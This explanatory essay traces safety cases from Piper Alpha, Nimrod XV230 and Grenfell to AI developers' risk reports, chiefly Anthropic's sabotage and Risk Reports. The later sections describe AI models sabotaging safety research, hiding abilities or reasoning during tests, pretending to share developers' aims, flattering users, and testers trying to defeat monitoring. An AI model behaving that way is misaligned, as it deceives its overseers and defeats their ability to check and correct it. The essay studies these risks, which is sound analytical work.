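| Hazard | What would be adequate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fire gets into the corridor | Front doors hold back fire for 30 minutes, and firefighters start work within 15 | Laboratory certificate for the doors; fire service records |
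| Smoke fills the staircase | Vents at the top of the stairs open automatically | Monthly test records |
| Fire climbs the outside wall | The wall panels do not burn | Test report on the panels |

The argument is that these three are the only serious routes by which fire and smoke could reach the other flats, and that the building has a good enough defence on each.

This case can fail even if every document in it is true. The laboratory tested the door properly, but with the door closed. If a fifth of the residents have disconnected the device that pulls their front door shut, one of them may run from a kitchen fire and leave the door open. An auditor who checked each document would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the step from "this type of door resists fire" to "the doors in this building will be shut". The case would also fail if the owner had forgotten to list a gas pipe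 that runs through the corridors as a hazard, even though the owner could still truthfully write that the building has a defence against every hazard on the list.

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, warned about a similar trap, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. A diagram includes the claim that the company has acceptably dealt with all identified hazards, but the log it cites is less clear-cut. Kelly also thought that large coloured diagrams of claims and evidence made their authors and readers overconfident.

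### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, the night crew on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines connecting the platform to others nearby, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. At the time of the fire, operators had to follow detailed equipment rules, and government inspectors checked that they did. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before, but Cullen found the visit too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. He also thought that detailed rules encouraged operators to satisfy the inspector and stop thinking about the dangers of their own platforms.

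Britain's offshore regulations of 1992 required each operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. After a transition period ending in 1995, no platform could operate unless HSE had accepted its case. The operator had to show that it had reduced the risks until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

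The operator chooses the arguments in a safety case, and the regulator challenges them. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, who worked for HSE in the 1990s and helped develop the offshore regime, explains that Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules as well, but that rules alone could not have kept up with changes in technology. Many companies run North Sea installations, which include drilling rigs, fixed steel platforms and floating production ships. Even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Wilkinson contrasts them with American nuclear submarines, which come in only a few classes, so the navy can write one set of rules for all of them.

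This seems to be the best argument for safety cases. It also implies that they are less useful where systems are similar and change slowly, because a good rulebook can record what everyone has learned. Frontier AI models change every few months, so they are more like the platforms than the submarines.

### Did the North Sea become safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that the paper gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. But the HSE figures Wilkinson cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case rules, so they can't show that the rules made platforms safer either.

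In the three decades after Piper Alpha, no British platform had a fire on the same scale. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because such disasters were rare to begin with. If the North Sea could have expected one every 20 years under the old rules, the chance of getting through t years without one by luck alone would be

P = e^(−t/20)

This is 37% after 20 years and 22% after 30. It would take 60 years without a disaster to bring it down to 5%.

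Gas leaks are much more common than disasters and can lead to them, so they ought to be a better measure of safety. But HSE began to collect detailed reports of offshore leaks only in October 1992, after Cullen had recommended it, so there is no comparable count from before the inquiry. The first years of a new count can also mislead, as they did with data breaches. Wilkinson points out that injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a major fire or explosion, since a company can prevent falls and cuts while neglecting its gas pipes.

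Even a perfect count would not show whether safety cases were the cause. Between 1988 and 1995, the government also made operators fit emergency valves to their pipelines and moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The disaster must also have frightened many managers into spending more on safety. All British platforms went through these changes in the same few years, so none stayed under the old rules for comparison.

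The best evidence Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy. It found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some organisations, writing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the money. However, Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a safety case may be inclined to think they learned from it.

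### Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod was a patrol aircraft based on an early jet airliner. Haddon-Cave (2013) recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, that Nimrods had circled over Piper Alpha on the night of the fire to help coordinate the rescue. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning, and about six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

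Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The danger had existed for decades. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people got used to them.

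The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of Nimrod XV230, and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the safety case missed the danger. New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005.

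1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct, known as Hazard H73, was in both groups.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open, and many entries recommended only "further work".
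3. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project. The team did not read the reports carefully, but approved them anyway.
4. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, also approved the work. Nobody there had read any of BAE Systems' reports.
5. The ministry's team then wrote the third phase, in which it assessed the hazards that were still open. It rated H73 "Tolerable".

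In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have been a "wake up call".

The file therefore listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, numbered and marked as unfinished. The process failed at the next stage, when somebody had to find out how close the fuel could get to the duct and what would happen if it leaked. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork, much as the theory of ritualism would predict. The RAF engineers and crews who knew the aircraft best had no part in writing the case, and very few knew that it existed.

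BAE Systems' part in the failure looks more calculated. Drawing attention to the open hazards would have meant more work before it could hand over the job. It would have had nothing to gain by keeping quiet if its customer had read the report.

Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident blamed three organisations and named individuals for doing the safety case badly, and it recommended that the ministry keep safety cases in a shorter form. Critics sometimes use the accident to argue that safety cases are themselves dangerous. Leveson's lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, overstate the review's findings by claiming that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave did believe that safety cases in the armed forces had become "positively dangerous", because long and glossy documents gave people a false sense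 of security. The Nimrod's safety case gave the ministry a reason to feel confident about an aircraft that was already dangerous.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson's main objection is that even honest and competent people writing a safety case can always find evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People look for evidence that supports the goal they have been given and interpret what they find in its favour. A team that has to prove that an aircraft is safe will therefore tend to collect successful tests and explain away unfavourable results. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats this bias as one of the main problems raised by both Leveson and Haddon-Cave, who complained about safety cases whose writers assumed safety when they should have managed risk.

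The bias gets worse when engineers check a system after building it. An article in Communications of the ACM on Leveson's approach to software safety argues that they then have a strong incentive to look for a small patch they can describe as safe enough, because a better solution might mean redesigning the whole system, which costs too much by that stage.

Leveson wants engineers to start from the ways a system could cause harm and then design those out. According to the slides, when analysts applied this method to an American missile defence system, they found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. Such a delay is expensive, which is good evidence that the analysis changed a decision. However, the account comes from Leveson, who invented the method,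 and no second team prepared a safety case for the same system for comparison.

Safety engineers disagree about how serious confirmation bias is in safety cases. According to the abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), producing a case free of it is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Ladkin saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew, as he wrote in a 2014 discussion titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* on a mailing list for safety engineers. He also knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to regulators who required a safety case and to civil aviation authorities who did not. This is a fair point against blaming the format, but the companies may have the same bias everywhere, and an informal impression of respected colleagues is weak evidence that they do not.

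### Checks that would have passed anything

Work that had no chance of finding a problem can also reassure a team. Rae and Alexander (2017) call this "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They see it in both past accidents and everyday safety work.

Two safety reviews can seem equally informative because they take the same number of weeks and fill the same number of pages, even if one catches far more faults. Suppose that 10% of aircraft types have a serious hidden fault and that a review approves every type that doesn't. If the review also approves 98% of the faulty types, the chance that an approved type is faulty is 9.8%, down from 10% before the review. If it approves only 30% of them, the chance is 3.2%.

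QinetiQ's staff approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, so they would have approved it whatever the reports contained. This was worse than having no adviser, because the ministry believed that somebody had checked the safety case.

Reviewers can apply the same test to any item in a safety case by asking how the result would have differed if the system were dangerous. For the block of flats, the laboratory certificate would be the same if half the front doors were propped open, but a surprise visit to see how many doors close properly would give a different result. A regulator could ask a company to answer this question for each major piece of evidence, though it would need its own experts to judge whether the answers were honest.

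### Tall buildings in England

In 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. Since October 2023, those responsible for occupied residential buildings in England of at least 18 metres or seven storeys have needed a safety case. They must assess and control the risks of fire and structural collapse, and summarise the safety case in a report. The person or company in charge of a building must apply for a certificate when the Building Safety Regulator tells them to.

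Most of these applicants had never written a safety case before, and the regulator has refused most of the applications it has assessed so far. Cascade Risk's *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases* reports that, of 1,679 valid applications, the regulator had assessed 567 and refused 73% of those, which is about 414 refusals and 153 acceptances. More than half of the refusals were subject to enforcement action. Since the other 1,112 applications were still waiting, the eventual refusal rate overall could be anything from 25% to 91%.

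Cascade Risk sees widespread difficulty in demonstrating compliance. That is plausible, but the early results may be worse than later ones because the regulator called in some of the tallest and largest buildings first, along with some that had dangerous cladding. The figure also reflects more than the quality of safety cases, since applicants can be refused a certificate for other failures, such as in their system for reporting dangerous occurrences or their plan for involving residents.

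The regulator's reasons for refusing certificates would help to settle this, but it has not published them. Brocade, which writes guides to the rules for people who manage such buildings, reports that the regulator told a freedom of information requester that it did not hold the reasons. Presumably it has them in individual files and has never collected them, because Brocade also says it deals with refusals case by case. The Building Safety Regulator's official statistics, *Building control approval application data*, cover permission for building work and not these certificates, though the regulator intends to publish data on investigations and enforcement.

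This is a missed opportunity, because a refused owner can find out what to fix but the owners of thousands of similar buildings cannot learn from the refusal. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the regulator is finding dangerous buildings or badly written reports about safe ones. A record of what each owner changed between a refusal and a later acceptance would show which. New fire doors and alarms would suggest that the duty was working. If most owners had only hired a consultant to rewrite the report, their response would look much more like coping behaviour.

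### Challenge, refusal and updating

Defenders of safety cases accept most of these criticisms but reply that a well-run regime already deals with them. Wilkinson, for instance, agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias and says it is why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on a regulator who challenges what the operator has written. The Nimrod review partly supports this, since nobody outside the project seriously questioned the case. But the project did have an official independent adviser, so requiring one is not enough. The adviser also needs time, expertise and a reason to look for mistakes. The auditors in Gujarat had no such reason until somebody other than the factory paid them.

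The railway record is less encouraging for advocates of safety cases. Cullen led another inquiry after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people. Haddon-Cave recounts that witnesses described rail companies' mandatory safety cases as bureaucratic documents, often written by outside consultants, that served mainly to comply with the regulations. One former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen had wanted offshore operators to give up these habits, but they had reappeared in a regime based on safety cases.

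Haddon-Cave recommended that the people who use and maintain the equipment help write the case, that it be kept short, and that it be renamed a "risk case" so that its writers would think about what could go wrong. Involving insiders is compatible with the call for independence if outsiders then challenge the case. Kelly thought the skills needed to challenge a case were the ones most often missing. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now gives its inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

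A challenge to a safety case carries more weight if the regulator can reject the case. The Ministry of Defence operated the Nimrod and also approved its safety case, so a rejection would have meant grounding its own aircraft or paying to modify them during a war. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military aviation, and the ministry created one. The English building regulator is willing to refuse certificates, but its refusals have less effect than HSE's can have offshore. An oil company cannot operate a platform without an accepted case, whereas residents usually stay in a building that has been refused a certificate. The regulator then has to use its other powers to get the repairs done.

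The third reply is that a safety case should change as the system does. The Nimrod safety case relied heavily on old design documents, although the aircraft was ageing and leaking. Reopening H73 when the duct on XV227 ruptured would have left nearly two years to act before XV230 was lost. Incident reports and safety cases can help each other here, since each reported failure is a chance to find the claim in the safety case that it contradicts. Companies can easily neglect these updates because they already have approval. A regulator could require an operator to name the claim that each reported failure contradicts.

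### How little anyone has tested

These replies are sensible, but hardly anyone has measured whether they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases "is poor". All three work at the University of York, which did much to develop the modern method, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits. The main study they found of the method's effectiveness, by Rinehart and others in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard other published accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

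The evidence for particular techniques is also weak. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that these researchers usually support a proposal with one example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

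The lack of trials is understandable. Companies rarely publish their safety cases. No manager would pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without, and a result from aircraft might not apply to hospitals. Habli and colleagues add that the same is true of most other safety work, so the fair question is whether a safety case does more good than spending the money on something else. One alternative, a strict technical standard for each industry, has not been properly tested either.

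Habli and colleagues recommend that researchers watch how engineers write safety cases, then compare rival explanations of what this work achieves. Some of these explanations should be unflattering. For example, the benefit might come mostly from the weeks engineers spend arguing about how their system could fail. If so, a tool that wrote the document automatically would remove most of that benefit.

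Researchers could test Leveson's argument more cheaply by giving several teams of engineers the same design, with serious flaws hidden in it. Half the teams would write a safety case, and the other half would spend the same time looking for ways to cause an accident. If the second group found many more of the flaws, regulators would have a good reason to ask for that search before the safety case. The experiment would not show whether managers would act on the flaws, which managers at BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence failed to do.

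## Safety cases and risk reports written by AI companies

The people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft already believed that it was safe, so its safety case changed nothing. The long documents that AI companies now publish about their models could also have no effect on the companies' decisions. A document can guide a decision only if people read it before they decide and its contents could change their minds. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published at least five documents arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. In the latest, it raised a risk rating it had given itself in February, but there is no public evidence that any of the five delayed a release.

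### The proposal of 2024

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposed that AI developers borrow the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) described how companies and governments might use one. The developer would write the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer would look for mistakes, and a board or regulator would decide. Everyone would treat the model as unsafe until the developer had argued convincingly that it was safe. A regulator could set a broad requirement, such as keeping risk acceptable, and use the case to judge whether the company had met it, without having to prescribe test methods that would soon be out of date.

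Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on three kinds of argument:

- The model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries to.
- The model is capable enough, but safeguards such as filters and monitoring prevent it.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but will not use its abilities that way.

They thought developers could use the argument from inability for the models of 2024, but warned that nobody knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous ones. Anthropic can no longer make part of that argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company now accepts that its models may give significant help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so its safety case for these weapons depends heavily on safeguards.

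In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues defined unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. No developer could show that a model's risk is below this threshold just by waiting. At that rate, by the same calculation as for North Sea disasters, it would take 30 million years for the chance of seeing no event by luck alone to fall to 5%. Running a million copies of the model for 30 years would not be a substitute, because the copies share the same flaws. Developers have to support such a number by argument, so a mistake in the argument matters more than a mistake in any single test.

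### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. All three work at the University of York, and Habli also co-wrote the review that found poor evidence for safety cases in general. They want AI developers to keep using safety cases. Clymer and Buhl justified safety cases for AI partly by their use in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues point out that this justification fails if AI developers do not also adopt those industries' techniques.

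Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most of the AI proposals have the developer assemble an argument only once the model is finished, to justify releasing it. They want AI developers to start as early as aircraft engineers, who argue that an engine is safe because of choices they made throughout its design and treat tests as only one part of the evidence. AI developers could, for instance, record how they chose the training data and what they did to keep dangerous material out of it.

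Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in specific proposals. One published template goes straight from the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack to test evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues limited their analysis to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model pursuing a slightly wrong goal would become a hazard under such a definition, and who would decide. They also criticise researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute for implying that a company's safety culture matters mainly for less capable models, when more capable ones could do more damage in a careless company.

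The complaint about timing is the most important one, because confirmation bias is harder to resist once the developer has paid for a model's training. However, the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers know roughly what an engine will do before they build it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do by testing it. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests, even if developers start early.

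Feakins and colleagues worked through an alternative safety case, which starts from the claim that a frontier AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two ways it could: the model helps someone make a weapon, or it pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. It must remove a hazard if it can, reduce the risk if it can't, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk.

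In the weapons example, the developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and a named person has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

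This alternative is better suited to catching hazards early, but it is only a demonstration. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research on various systems rather than from one real model, so nobody can tell whether the method would have found a fault that an ordinary pre-release review missed.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks developers should write risk reports instead of safety cases, because trying to build a safety case distorts their reasoning. This is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Anthropic chose the name "Risk Report", but each of its reports still has to reach a rating the company can defend.

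### What Anthropic published, and when

Anthropic began with a pilot on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the pilot's authors described how the team made a few dozen small claims about the models and its monitoring. For each of nine routes to catastrophe, the team then wrote a couple of pages on why the risk was low.

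Two of the company's later reports cover several models and several kinds of risk. The table compares them with the two earlier sabotage reports. METR, named in the table, is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Report | Central claim | Reviewer outside Anthropic | Redactions | Models' status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | METR | Some passages, which METR saw | Already released |
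| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | METR | Some passages, which METR saw | Already released |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Risk from misalignment and from weapons is very low | METR, for the section on automated research | At least five passages, which METR saw | Already in use |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Both risks are low | None requested | Several, including one whole incident | Already in use, one of them only inside Anthropic |

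All four reports came out after people had started using the models. Anthropic (2025) based the pilot mainly on the situation in early summer, months before publication. Anthropic had said in advance that the Opus 4.6 report would follow "shortly after the launch". Executives may have seen drafts, or the evidence behind them, before they approved a release. But outsiders cannot check this, and no outside reviewer could have published an objection before the release.

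Under its own policy, Anthropic had to make an argument about sabotage only once a model could automate enough AI research. The company had decided that Opus 4.6 could not, but it wrote a report anyway. Anthropic (2026) explained that it did so because ruling out this capability had come to depend on judgments that were "more subjective than we would like".

METR's reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. METR (2026) also found that the section on automated research in February's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise that section too.

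These are substantive corrections, and more than the Nimrod's independent adviser achieved. But the models stayed in use while METR reviewed the arguments for them. If METR had found a serious flaw, it would have been asking Anthropic to withdraw a product, which is harder than delaying one.

Anthropic also corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than Opus 4.6. It published the document on 7 April and clarified on 10 April that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader of the original could easily have overestimated how well Anthropic had tested its defences.

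### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's second Risk Report runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting for reasons its makers would reject, is the closest thing to a detailed safety case that a leading developer has published. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and unknown kinds that appear only in certain situations. For each kind i it multiplies three quantities and adds up the results:

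Risk = Σ Pᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ

where P is the chance that the misalignment exists, H is the harm it would cause if nobody intervened, and U is the share of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards would fail to prevent.

The formula is true by definition, but P and U both depend on the claim that Claude models are bad at hiding what they are doing. As an invented example, suppose that Anthropic puts P at 1% and U at 10%, so that the expected harm is 0.1% of H. If the models turn out to be good at hiding what they are doing, Anthropic's tests could have missed the misalignment, so P would be higher, and its monitors could miss the resulting behaviour, so U would be higher too. With P at 5% and U at 80%, the expected harm would be 4% of H, which is 40 times the original estimate. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about hiding did.

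The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down or at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in tests. The blogger also disagrees with Anthropic that its eight routes to disaster cover the risk well enough, because the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind and a disaster may happen in some other way.

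Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after several companies disclosed that models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The Next Web reported that senior staff disagreed about the decision. The change is some evidence that Anthropic did not write the report only to reassure people.

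### A missing hazard

The correction to February's report is the best evidence that Anthropic uses these documents to admit mistakes. Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of anything they would have flagged.

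February's report rated the weapons risk as very low while the gap was still open. Anthropic now rates the risk for that period as low rather than very low, and admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report left out a source of risk, much as a safety case for a block of flats would if it omitted the gas pipe.

Anthropic later had a model search everything people had typed on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

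This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its contracting firms could probably have hired a malicious person, especially to carry out such exercises, so that person's questions would have looked most normal in the 378 conversations. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20, and reading the other 348 would not have taken long.

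Anthropic closed the gap in April, so the repair is not evidence that the company learned anything from writing the August report. Its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires each report to describe noteworthy changes to, and failures of, the protections described in the previous one. That rule probably made the gap harder to leave out of the report. Anthropic said that it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same one, and that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports but was won over by how much alarming information the company chose to reveal.

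### Moving the threshold

There are also signs of coping in how Anthropic changed one of its policy's risk thresholds. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In May 2026 the company changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August it concluded that its models may give relevant people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Meeting it would have committed Anthropic to applying its protections to a wider range of uses.

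Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about. That is plausible, because the old phrase is vague and a good textbook might also significantly help. thezvi accepts a model substituting for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all the others. thezvi also expects any leading developer to move a threshold if its model technically crosses it without seeming dangerous. To judge whether Anthropic's change was a clarification or an excuse, outsiders would need to know what its tests had found when it proposed the change.

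In a milder example from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that a shorter interval encouraged rushed ones. Both statements may be true, but the change also meant that tests finished that late would no longer break the rule.

### Outside review and redactions

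Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, can also request a review. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

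Anthropic's rules for the full reviews it commissions are sensible. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for revenue, and may publish its criticisms. The factories' auditors in Gujarat had none of this independence. The weakness in Anthropic's rules is that it can publish most reports without a full review.

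Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting text: legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and individuals' privacy. It promises to mark every redaction and, where possible, to explain it briefly. These grounds are reasonable in principle. For example, an exact account of how somebody got around a weapons filter would help others do the same. But Anthropic removed a whole appendix from February's report, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so to withhold dangerous information or to hide an embarrassing mistake.

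Anthropic gives the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. It also had its model Mythos 5 review the August draft using internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes to produce, called the misalignment section candid but criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' behaviour. It said Anthropic could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the incident out of the published report.

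A review by a Claude model is poor evidence that Claude models are safe, because a model that hid its aims well would also write a reassuring review. The review's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, and they give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a specific reason to ask an outsider to read the missing pages.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR tried to get around this by writing its own report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out no information from the companies that was important to its conclusions. That statement is more informative than a company's own list of reasons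 for redaction, because METR had less to gain from hiding bad news. But the companies took part voluntarily, and one that disliked the result could decline next time.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

OpenAI keeps its legal commitments separate from its wider safety policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework required by the EU's Code of Practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, "including our internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The company explains that it wants the older framework to evolve with the science and use its own definitions of risk.

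Anthropic similarly deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework because it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the worst risks. But a legal document can also be the broader one. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic's August Risk Report does not treat as one of its main threats. thezvi found that omission odd.

The economic account suggests a less flattering reason for the division: companies may put their ambitious promises outside the legal framework because breaking a promise inside it can lead to a fine. Some of OpenAI's wording fits this reading. The company writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, and that it will hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed".

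Other parts of the framework are stricter. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. It also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. These promises would oblige OpenAI to write something very like a safety case. But the public cannot check whether it does, because the framework commits OpenAI to publishing "details of these assessments" but not the Model Report it prepares for the EU.

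Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) includes version 3.0, from September 2025, in a comparison of company frameworks with the EU Code. Google DeepMind goes further than OpenAI in one respect, since it uses the term "safety case" and says that it reviews one before launching a model that has reached a relevant danger threshold. This is the right time for a review, but outsiders would need to see a completed case and the decision that followed it to judge whether the review can stop a launch.

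### Did any release change?

Anthropic has said that it does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that the August report describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company told Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, so the decision may not be based on risk. Its staff already use Model 2 heavily for coding and for producing data, although the model has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Keeping Model 2 internal protects the public from misuse but does not address sabotage of Anthropic's own research.

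OpenAI provides a better example. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote in a letter that OpenAI also put a training run on hold while it validated safeguards. Such costly delays are good evidence that an assessment affected a decision. But OpenAI's models had also been involved in serious incidents that summer, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the response was due to its written rules and how much to the incidents.

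### Poor measurements and fast releases

AI developers are still working out what to measure, whereas an oil platform's operator can measure the pressure in a pipe. Developers' best tests also stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic wrote that its clearest tests of research ability no longer detect gains, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's review, also found that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research unchanged but with noticeably less conviction.

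The remaining measures differ on how far Model 2 is ahead of Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 leads by about 1.5 points, which thezvi equates with roughly a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 only 50.3%. A reader who saw just one of these results could misjudge how much had changed.

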